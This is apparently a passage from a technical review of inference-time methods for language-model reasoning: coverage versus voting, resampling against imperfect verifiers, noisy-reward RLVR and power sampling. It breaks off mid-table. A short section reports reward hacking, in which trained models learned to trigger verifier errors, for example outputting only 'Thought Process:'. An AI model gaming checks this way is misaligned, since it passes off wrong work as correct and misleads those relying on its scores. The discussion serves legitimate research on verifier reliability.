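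Voting had to level off, because a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common. The reward model could in principle have picked out a rare correct answer, but only by scoring it above thousands of wrong ones, which is hard for a verifier that makes mistakes.

### Where coverage and voting end up

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) work out what happens to coverage and voting as the number of samples grows without limit. Coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of success, since even a rare correct answer eventually turns up. The proportion of each answer among the samples approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins the vote. Voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

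On a problem where the right answer is possible but isn't the most probable one, drawing more samples raises coverage towards 100% and lowers voting accuracy towards zero. Bay and Yearick call the overall difference between coverage and voting accuracy the identifiability gap.

They measured the gap on samples that other researchers had released, including those of Brown and colleagues. The models in these tests had all received some training after pretraining. For a base model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports the same three measures for a model with about one billion parameters. The table combines the results:

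| Model and test | Samples per problem | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| 1B base model, GSM8K | 32 | 21% | 46% | 77% |

Voting more than doubled the base model's accuracy without a verifier or further training. But for about 31% of the problems, the right answer was among the 32 samples and the vote didn't return it.

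The MATH-500 results also give some support to latent ability. Only about 20% of the problems had a success rate above one half, but voting got 45% right. In more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model was wrong on most attempts, but its errors were scattered enough that the right answer was still the most common. A single sample understates what the model can do on such problems, and voting finds the right answer without an answer key.

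Bay and Yearick describe the identifiability gap as the problems that a model can solve but whose correct answers it can't pick out from its samples. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses, which become more likely as the number of samples grows, so the gap probably overstates how many problems the model can solve.

With unlimited samples, coverage would approach 100% for any model whose sampler discards no tokens, whereas the modal ceiling depends on the model and its sampler settings. Drawing more samples cannot raise the modal ceiling, so using it avoids the problem of choosing k in pass@k. However, it does not count a correct solution that a model finds by sound reasoning but less often than some wrong answer.

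### Agreement is an unreliable guide

A system could avoid voting on problems where the most common answer is likely to be wrong if there were a way to identify them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two possible signals on hard science questions: agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about its next token. Neither identified the problems on which voting would do harm. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that even in the fifth of cases with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

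For the small models in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard problems. Their total score may not have fallen, though, because voting can gain much more on one problem than it loses on another. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a probability of 10%, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points. If the right answer instead had a probability of 40% and the strongest wrong answer 10%, voting would raise accuracy by almost 60 points, enough to offset the loss on about six problems of the first kind.

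Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Switching modes leaves the weights unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, which makes them harder to outvote. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But the models also made fewer errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

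Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers the model seemed confident in, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of comparisons. At least with eight samples per problem, weighting answers by confidence did not recover the correct answers that voting missed.

### Coverage without identifiability

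The modal ceiling limits methods that only count answers. A selector can also read the answers, but Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that high coverage doesn't guarantee a selector can recognise a good candidate.

The simplest case of their proof amounts to a model that answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. Ten samples contain the right answer 99.9% of the time. But the samples have the same distribution whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", so a selector that sees only the samples must behave the same way in both cases. If it favours "yes", it does better than chance when "yes" is right and worse when "no" is right, so it can't do better than chance in both cases, however many samples it sees.

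The general version has M possible answers, exactly one of them bad, and a model that picks among them at random. With M = 100, 99% of the samples are good, but nothing in them indicates which answer is bad. A random pick would usually be good here, but the proof shows that more samples can increase coverage without providing the information needed to select among them.

The proof assumes that the selector has no other information about the right answer. A real selector also has the problem itself, which in mathematics usually determines the answer, so how much it can recover depends on how well it uses that information. Sometimes the available evidence is insufficient. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) studied systems that choose among programs by running them on tests written by a model. In four comparisons, even the best possible use of the test results left accuracy between 5.4 and 18.6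 points below coverage. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, right and wrong programs often behaved identically on every generated test, so no selection rule that used only those tests could tell them apart.

### How much a better selector recovers

Selectors that read the candidates can do much better than a vote. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each of 500 software bugs. A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. Their selector used critics to reject bad candidates, then compared the rest in pairs. It had no access to the tests that the researchers used for grading. The candidates it chose fixed 76.4% of the bugs, which is 78% of the gain that an oracle verifier would have given. On hard competition mathematics, a selector of this kind raised accuracy from 48.8%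 to 71.2%, with coverage at 75.0%.

A comparison can be useful even when it is only slightly better than chance. If a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ, and its r votes are independent, the chance that the majority of its votes is wrong is at most

e^(−2rσ²).

If a judge is right 55% of the time, about 600 votes guarantee an error rate below 5%. But if it prefers the wrong candidate 55% of the time, repeating the question makes the wrong choice more likely, just as extra samples can in majority voting.

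These results cover correct answers that appear within eight attempts, which are far more common than one in 500. They are good evidence that a system can use moderately rare successes without an answer key, but weak evidence that it could find the rarest ones.

They also leave open how much credit belongs to the generator. In one experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a judge choose from a fixed set of candidate fixes from a Qwen model, and changed only what the judge could see. Giving it access to the surrounding code raised the share of bugs fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%, an improvement that came entirely from better selection.

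Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, separated the contributions more directly. They drew four answers per problem from small open models. Coverage was higher than majority-vote accuracy by 6 points on GSM8K, 12 on MATH-500 and 18 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. When the answers disagreed, a checker reviewed the different candidates and could overrule the vote. They used the same instructions and candidates with two different checkers:

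| Who checks the answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| A stronger model | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |

The changes are relative to majority voting. The stronger model did even better when it could reason freely instead of filling in a structured form, which suggests that its ability mattered more than the procedure.

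Overruling a vote takes strong evidence, because the vote itself carries information. Suppose that an answer with three of the four votes is right 60% of the time and an answer with one vote 15%. Their odds of being right are 1.5 and about 0.18, so a checker's approval should outweigh the vote only if the checker is at least 8.5 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. Agrawal and colleagues estimated such thresholds before testing the checkers, and the thresholds correctly predicted that self-checking would fail and the stronger checker would help.

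The stronger checker may have known how to solve many of the problems. Agrawal and colleagues altered half of the problems and kept only the altered versions that this checker had answered correctly. On the original problems, the checker still improved on the vote by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. If a system returns the right answer only because a stronger model picked it, the result is poor evidence about the weaker model that wrote the candidates.

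### What pass@k can still establish

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to probe the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. On this reading, the answer key is only for marking the samples, and a user doesn't need access to it. The claim that a model produces a correct solution within k samples can then hold even if the user can't tell which solution is correct. If the right answer comes up three times in 32 samples, the model has produced it, even if a vote over the samples returns a different answer. Whether those three samples show ability or luck depends on the reasoning in them, and the failed vote doesn't settle that question.

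A second claim is that pass@k indicates what training could bring out. This also partly holds when the user has no verifier, because one is available during RLVR. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved at different stages. Versions with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards, and Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier figure as a low-compute test of whether training will work. However, versions saved later in pretraining were probably better at many things, so the pattern doesn't prove that training worked by finding the particular successes that pass@k had counted.

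Training may also make a model lose the rare successes behind a high pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that pass@1 can rise while coverage at 256 samples falls.

The stronger claim, that the starting model's pass@k is an upper limit on what training can reach, does not hold in general. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. They drew at most 32 samples, so the original pretrained model might have caught up with more samples. *AuXSpec* provides a clearer counterexample. Its trained model solved 88.2% of problems with eight samples, while the starting model solved 85.7% with 256.

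Claims about usefulness need a verifier that the user would have. *QEncodeBench* (2026), a test of programs for quantum computers, has one, because exhaustive simulation can check each program. Its pass@k is therefore also the success rate of a system that samples and checks. Without such a verifier, comparing one model's coverage with another model's single-attempt accuracy is misleading. Brown and colleagues report that, with enough samples, the weaker models overtook the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, on all five tasks. For formal proofs, a user could run the same proof checker and get the benefit. For the two mathematics tasks, the weaker models had thousands of attempts and the answer key, while GPT-4o had one attempt and no answer key.

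## Resampling against a verifier that makes mistakes

Most verifiers available to users are useful but imperfect. Unit tests miss bugs, and language models acting as judges approve some bad solutions. The simplest way to use such a verifier is to sample until it accepts an answer, then return that answer. With an oracle verifier, this method eventually solves any problem that the model has some chance of solving. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the method may keep failing however many samples the system draws.

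### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 100 times in 298, or about 34% of the time. In general, Bayes' rule gives

chance that an accepted answer is right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f),

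where p is the model's success rate, t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more of them makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a right answer after N samples is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample. In the example s is 2.98%, which gives:

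| Samples | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% |

This verifier is nearly as good as a perfect one with ten samples, but its mistakes account for almost all of the failures with a thousand.

As when a model filters its own answers, the verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio t/f, which is 50 here. On the candy-hearts problem, with a success rate of one in 500, resampling with the same verifier would return the right answer only 9% of the time. Rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling, which would fall from 34% to 20% if the verifier in the example accepted only half of them. But if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, rejecting right ones would only mean drawing more samples.

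The formula assumes that the system returns the first accepted answer or picks one at random. A system that ranks the accepted answers or votes among them uses extra information and may do better.

Requiring two independent approvals would raise the ceiling to 96%, but rerunning a unit test gives the same verdict, and different judges tend to share mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio t/f fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

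### Unit tests as the verifier

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for unit tests on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

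Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct rose roughly in a straight line with the model's single-attempt accuracy, across several model families. Coding problems with poor tests caused most of this effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

A weak model can therefore never match one attempt by a strong model if

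strong model's accuracy with one attempt > weak model's accuracy among programs that pass the tests.

For example, suppose the strong model is right 85% of the time, and the weak model's programs that pass the verifier are right 80% of the time. Even with unlimited sampling, the weak model reaches 80% at best. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models fell short of GPT-4o in this way. Weaker models did overtake GPT-4o on mathematics problems in Brown and colleagues' work, but there the samples were checked against an answer key, which prevented false positives.

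Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, though it looks like the opposite, because the two use "false-positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If GPT-4o were right 85% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 5% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. Together, the results show that a test suite's error rate depends on which model wrote the programs.

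### When false positives have a cost

In practice a wrong program that passes its tests may be worse than no program, because somebody may install it, but so far the two have counted the same. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a score of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave a score of 0 if nothing passed. They did not count computing time. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

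A program accepted on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong, even though each sample is independent of the ones before, because problems differ in difficulty. The model usually solves an easy problem within the first few attempts, so a problem that is still unsolved after several rejections is probably a hard one, where most accepted programs are wrong.

Their simplified model for Llama 3.1 8B shows how fast this happens. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. These assumptions give:

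| Attempt, if the tests rejected all earlier ones | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that an accepted program is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

If accepting a wrong program loses as much as accepting a right one gains, an attempt is worthwhile only while an accepted program is right more than half the time, so the system should stop after two attempts. If it loses ten times as much, the threshold is 91%, and even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

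Stroebl and colleagues use hypothetical penalties for false positives and don't estimate the harm false positives do in any real use. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% wrong when the first acceptance came on the second attempt, 35% on the third or fourth, and 49% on the fifth to eighth. Rao and colleagues were concerned with lucky guesses that reach the right answer by broken logic, so many of the solutions judged wrong may have had the right final answer. A language model that judged the same solutions found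 at most about half as many errors.

This matters for latent ability because an imperfect verifier is most likely to misjudge successes that first appear after hundreds of attempts.

### How well the result has aged

The strongest model in the 2024 study was GPT-4o, and current models solve nearly all of HumanEval. Bayes' rule applies to any model, but the measured ceilings and the best numbers of attempts may not apply to current ones. Newer evidence on resampling with unit tests is limited. Iyengar reused the HumanEval and MBPP programs from the earlier study and ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Stronger models' wrong programs again passed more often, but the three models tested on CodeContests were also from 2024. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most CodeContests problems, but accepted many on a few.

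The extended tests are also imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of these supposed false positives were wrong. Some problems don't specify what a program should do with unusual input, such as an empty list, and the extended tests may accept only one choice. The true ceilings may therefore be higher than Stroebl and colleagues measured.

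*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) argues that adding tests can never fully solve the problem. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests about 90% of the time. The paper gives six examples of bugs in widely used Python libraries that the libraries' own tests had missed. One function was supposed to list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no element in its original place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. The bug had no effect on sequences that were already sorted. Given the sequence 1, 0, however, the function accepted the unchanged sequence as a valid rearrangement.

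A requirement written in the proof language Lean separated the faulty version from the corrected one in all six cases. But the researchers picked these six from about twenty attempts, so they don't show how common such bugs are. A formal requirement can also be incomplete. A program that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy the requirement for this function.

They also tested two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on small programming tasks with formal requirements. Each model tried to prove either that its program met the requirement or that it failed. The models never proved that a program failed the requirement after it had passed the tests, but for most of the passing programs they couldn't prove it either way. Those programs may well have been correct, so the experiment shows how rarely these models could prove that a passing program met the requirement, but doesn't estimate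 how often the tests were wrong.

A deliberate search for false positives can find many more of them than ordinary sampling. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which an attacker looked for fixes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. The attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled bugs with a single attempt and 28.5% when it could keep trying.

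Tests that accept wrong programs also weaken coverage as evidence of ability when the same tests decide what counts as solved. If a model can't solve a problem but one in 1,000 of its wrong programs passes the tests, each attempt is as likely to succeed by luck as a random guess on the AIME. Large-k results in programming are therefore stronger evidence than AIME results only if the tests are thorough.

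### The same answers with different verifiers

In the studies above, the generator and the verifier's error rate usually changed together. An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* held the generator fixed. Its author, Hou, generated 16,384 answers once, 32 to each of 512 GSM8K problems. They came from the one-billion-parameter base model whose accuracy more than doubled with majority voting. Hou then used verifiers of different quality to choose one answer per problem from this fixed set. To make a verifier worse, Hou flipped a share of its verdicts at random:

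| How the system chose among the 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53% |
| Verifier with 30% flipped | 29% |
| Verifier with 50% flipped | 21% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 46% |
| No selection | 21% |

Coverage is 77% in every row, because the answers are the same, so the whole range from 21% to 77% comes from selection.

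A verifier that is right 70% of the time did much worse than a majority vote. The format check was useless because about 94% of the model's answers already had the right format, and it removed the rest without regard to whether the number was correct.

Bayes' rule explains why flipping only 10% of a verifier's verdicts does so much damage. Such a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time on a problem, an accepted answer is right 90% of the time. If the model is right one time in ten, that falls to 50%, and at one in 500, to about 2%. The verifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but it is of little use for identifying the rare successes that claims about latent ability depend on.

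### Training with the same flawed verifier

Hou also used these verifiers to give rewards in RLVR, starting from the same model. After 80 training steps, a perfect grader marked one answer from the trained model to each of 1,319 test problems. Training with the perfect verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two training runs with 10% of verdicts flipped reached 42.1% and 45.9%, which is 91% and 106% of that gain. The 106% is presumably due to chance variation between runs. Selection with the verifier that flipped 10% of verdicts kept only 57% of its possible gain.

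When 30% of the verifier's verdicts were flipped, selection kept 14% of its gain. Two training runs kept 61% and 83% of their gains, measured on a separate set of problems after 60 steps. Training with the format check kept 30% and 16%.

The main reason is that training averages over many verdicts. Each step used 256 answers, so 80 steps drew on about 20,000 verdicts, and random errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Selection picks one answer to one problem, so a single false acceptance can lead to a wrong choice.

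Flipping verdicts at random also leaves right answers with a higher average reward. If ε is the share of verdicts flipped, a right answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε. At 10% these are 0.9 and 0.1, so training still favours right answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, for an idealised version of GRPO, learning continues as long as t is greater than f. The size of t − f then affects how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. In their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

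Selection depends on the ratio t/f, while training depends mainly on the difference t − f. The verifier in the first example accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, so its difference is 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. If its errors were random, it would be almost perfect for training, but a system that used it for selection would return a wrong answer two times in three.

Hou goes further and argues that GRPO's scoring within each group exactly removes the average effect of the flips. This is too strong, because the flips add variation of their own, so the standard deviation in GRPO's formula doesn't shrink in proportion to the difference in rewards. By Rad and colleagues' formula, flipping 10% of verdicts at a success rate of 18% reduces the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers by about 28%. The optimiser may make up for some of this by adjusting the size of its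 steps.

### How far one small experiment can carry the claim

Hou tested one small model on one easy benchmark and did only one training run with the perfect verifier. The 57% and the 91% are also shares of different gains. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection among 32 answers still added about 32 points, more than training added with a perfect verifier. The experiment supports the claim that noise removes a smaller share of the benefit from training than from selection, but not the claim that training gives better results.

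Results from a larger model support the half about training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and measured the average share of unit tests passed. This share rose from 48.7% to 88.4% with correct rewards, and to 86.3% when they inverted the test results for a random 10% of programs. Training with the inverted results therefore kept about 95% of the gain, close to Hou's result. Inverting the results for whole groups of programs at once did less harm, with a loss of only about two points even at a rate of 30%.

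All of these errors were random, but real verifiers usually make the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) therefore object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random flips are a poor model of a wrong answer key. They also found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" labels in an earlier study were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers it had produced itself. With every label wrong, accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than after training on correct labels, and for k above 1 the model's pass@k was below the base model's. With 10% of labels wrong, the noise level where Hou's result is clearest, the loss was only 1.5 points, so the two studies' results don't differ much there. Human errors in a set of database queries lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, but about 62% of those labels were wrong.

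Persistent errors can also be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the original MBPP tests with training it on the extended ones. The leaky original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the resulting models were only 0.20 points apart on new problems.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that what matters is whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's error. In one controlled study, training against a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers with a typical reasoning opener, and after training 94% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:". Such mistakes may be rare at first, but training makes the answers that trigger them more common, so the values of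 t and f measured before training no longer apply.

The trained model's score may not show this if the same verifier also grades the test. Hou first evaluated the models trained on the format check with that same check, and their accuracy appeared close to 100%. Their accuracy was 26.0% and 22.5% under the perfect grader.

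## Better samplers that need no verifier

Best-of-N selection, voting and resampling all draw many candidate answers and then choose among them. Another approach changes how the sampler generates an answer, to improve the single answer a base model returns. If this works without an outside signal of correctness, a verifier can't explain the success, and the case for crediting the model is stronger. The result is also relevant to the dispute over training, because the weights stay the same.

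Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, power sampling.

### The target distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes the complete text x. Power sampling tries to draw x with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α,

where α is greater than 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows without limit only the most probable text remains. Karan and Du used α = 4, so a text that is three times as probable as another under the model becomes 81 times as probable.

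A temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time, without regard to what comes later. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. It first chooses between planning (40%) and guessing (60%). If it plans, it gets the right answer 95% of the time, and if it guesses, 55%. The three ways of sampling then give:

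| Complete text | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, wrong answer | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Guess, right answer | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, wrong answer | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Right answer in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

The low temperature favours guessing because guessing is more probable at the first step. Power sampling compares complete texts, and the most probable one begins with a plan because the probability of guessing is split between two texts.

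This calculation doesn't take correctness into account, so power sampling helps only if the model's more probable texts tend to be correct. If planning led to the wrong answer 95% of the time, power sampling would lower the chance of a right answer from 35% to 31%.

How power sampling affects a rare success depends on how probable each wrong text is. Suppose that the only correct solution to the candy-hearts problem is a single text with a probability of 1 in 500. If the rest of the probability is spread evenly over 10,000 wrong texts, power sampling with α = 4 returns the correct one 94% of the time. If one of the wrong texts has a probability of 1%, that rate drops to 0.16%. Real solutions are hundreds of tokens long and far less probable, but the result depends only on the ratios between the texts' probabilities.

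### Revising a draft

Drawing from the target directly would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible text, which is infeasible. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far. It keeps everything before that position and has the model rewrite the rest.
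3. It replaces the old version with the new one with probability min(1, r), where r = [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]. Here q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version.
4. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

Dividing by q corrects for the bias of the low-temperature rewriting. In the example, the algorithm always accepts a rewrite that replaces a guess with a plan, but accepts one that replaces a plan with a guess only 16% of the time. Rewrites that guess are more common, and over many revisions this balances their lower acceptance rate at the proportions in the last column.

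The acceptance step scores candidates, so it is a verifier in the broad sense. But researchers call the method verifier-free because the scores come entirely from the model's own probabilities, with no outside check on correctness.

The sampler makes the model generate about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of revisions per block, B is the block length in tokens and T is the answer length in tokens. For competition problems, where the average answer is 679 tokens long, the model generates 8.84 times as many. This multiple grows with the length of the answer because later revisions can rewrite the text from any earlier point, so an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many. Karan and Du estimate that using the sampler on a set of problems takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. However,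 the sampler needs this extra generation for every answer, whereas training is done once.

### Scores beside trained models

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on MATH problems, for which they used other researchers' code. Ji and colleagues later added majority voting over 16 answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
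| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 78.9% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain that training produced, without any training or answer key. This is strong evidence that most of this gain doesn't need new abilities in the weights. But lowering the temperature achieved 67% of the gain without extra compute. Power sampling added only about 6 points beyond that, and a majority vote did better than power sampling.

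The programming results are less informative about training, because the training covered only mathematics. The largest difference was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where power sampling scored 73.2% and the trained model 13.4%. Training had lowered that model's score from 21.3%, so the comparison is poor evidence that sampling can replace successful training.

Power sampling also avoided the loss of coverage that often follows RLVR. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than the trained model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

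### Faster versions

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated revisions with a look ahead. They proved that power sampling gives each possible next token a weight of

(probability of the token)^α × (future factor),

where the future factor is the sum of p^α over all the ways the text could continue. In the example, it is 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, which is enough to reverse the preference for guessing. Their sampler estimates the factor from eight sampled continuations for each of eight leading candidates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy rose slightly to 75.8%.

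The sampler added only 1 point to the MATH500 score of a model already trained with GRPO, compared with about 10 points for the model without GRPO. This fits the view that GRPO had already done much of the same sharpening.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the revisions but concentrates them where the model is uncertain about its next token. The method skips blocks in which the model is confident throughout and considers five rewrites at a time elsewhere. On the same software, it ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler. It had the best or joint-best score among the untrained methods in five of nine comparisons, though these scores are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of four uncertainty thresholds for each benchmark. In repeated runs, the improvement over the original sampler was statistically significant on MATH500 but not on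 the other two benchmarks.

### Whether the target explains the gains

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers don't reach p^α with realistic amounts of computation. They found that the original algorithm behaves much like a hill climber, accepting rewrites mainly when they are more probable. They also examined Power-SMC, a variant that develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. When it developed 64 at once, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

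A much simpler method gave similar results on MATH500. It ran 16 low-temperature samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling alone. The gains therefore seem to come from searching for probable texts, whether or not the search samples from p^α. Talwar and colleagues compared the method's accuracy with that of Power-SMC, not the original algorithm, so the evidence on the original is less direct.

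They then trained models to match p^α more closely, using the original model's log-probabilities as the reward and no answer key. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so p^α favours short texts. The usual samplers avoid this problem partly because they don't match p^α closely. The instruction-trained version of the model did improve, from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA.

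This criticism weakens the theory behind power sampling more than the case for crediting the model, because searching for texts to which the model assigns high probability still uses no outside information about the answer.

Sharpening can also interfere with voting. Suppose a model has three correct solutions, each with a probability of 10%, and one wrong solution with a probability of 14%, while every other text is very improbable. With α = 4, the chance of a correct answer rises from 30% to 44%, but the chance of the wrong one rises from 14% to 56%. A single answer is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many answers changes from right to wrong. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Voting over power samples did worse than voting over ordinary samples in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 18.5 points.

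The problem arises because power sampling compares individual texts, while a vote adds up all the texts that reach the same answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes sharpening the probabilities of the final answers instead. In the example, that would raise the probability of the correct answer to about 95%. As the sharpening increases, this method turns into majority voting.

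### Easier and harder benchmarks

An October 2026 test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with RLVR on problems of different difficulty. Each trained model started from the same base model that the sampler used:

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary sampling, temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
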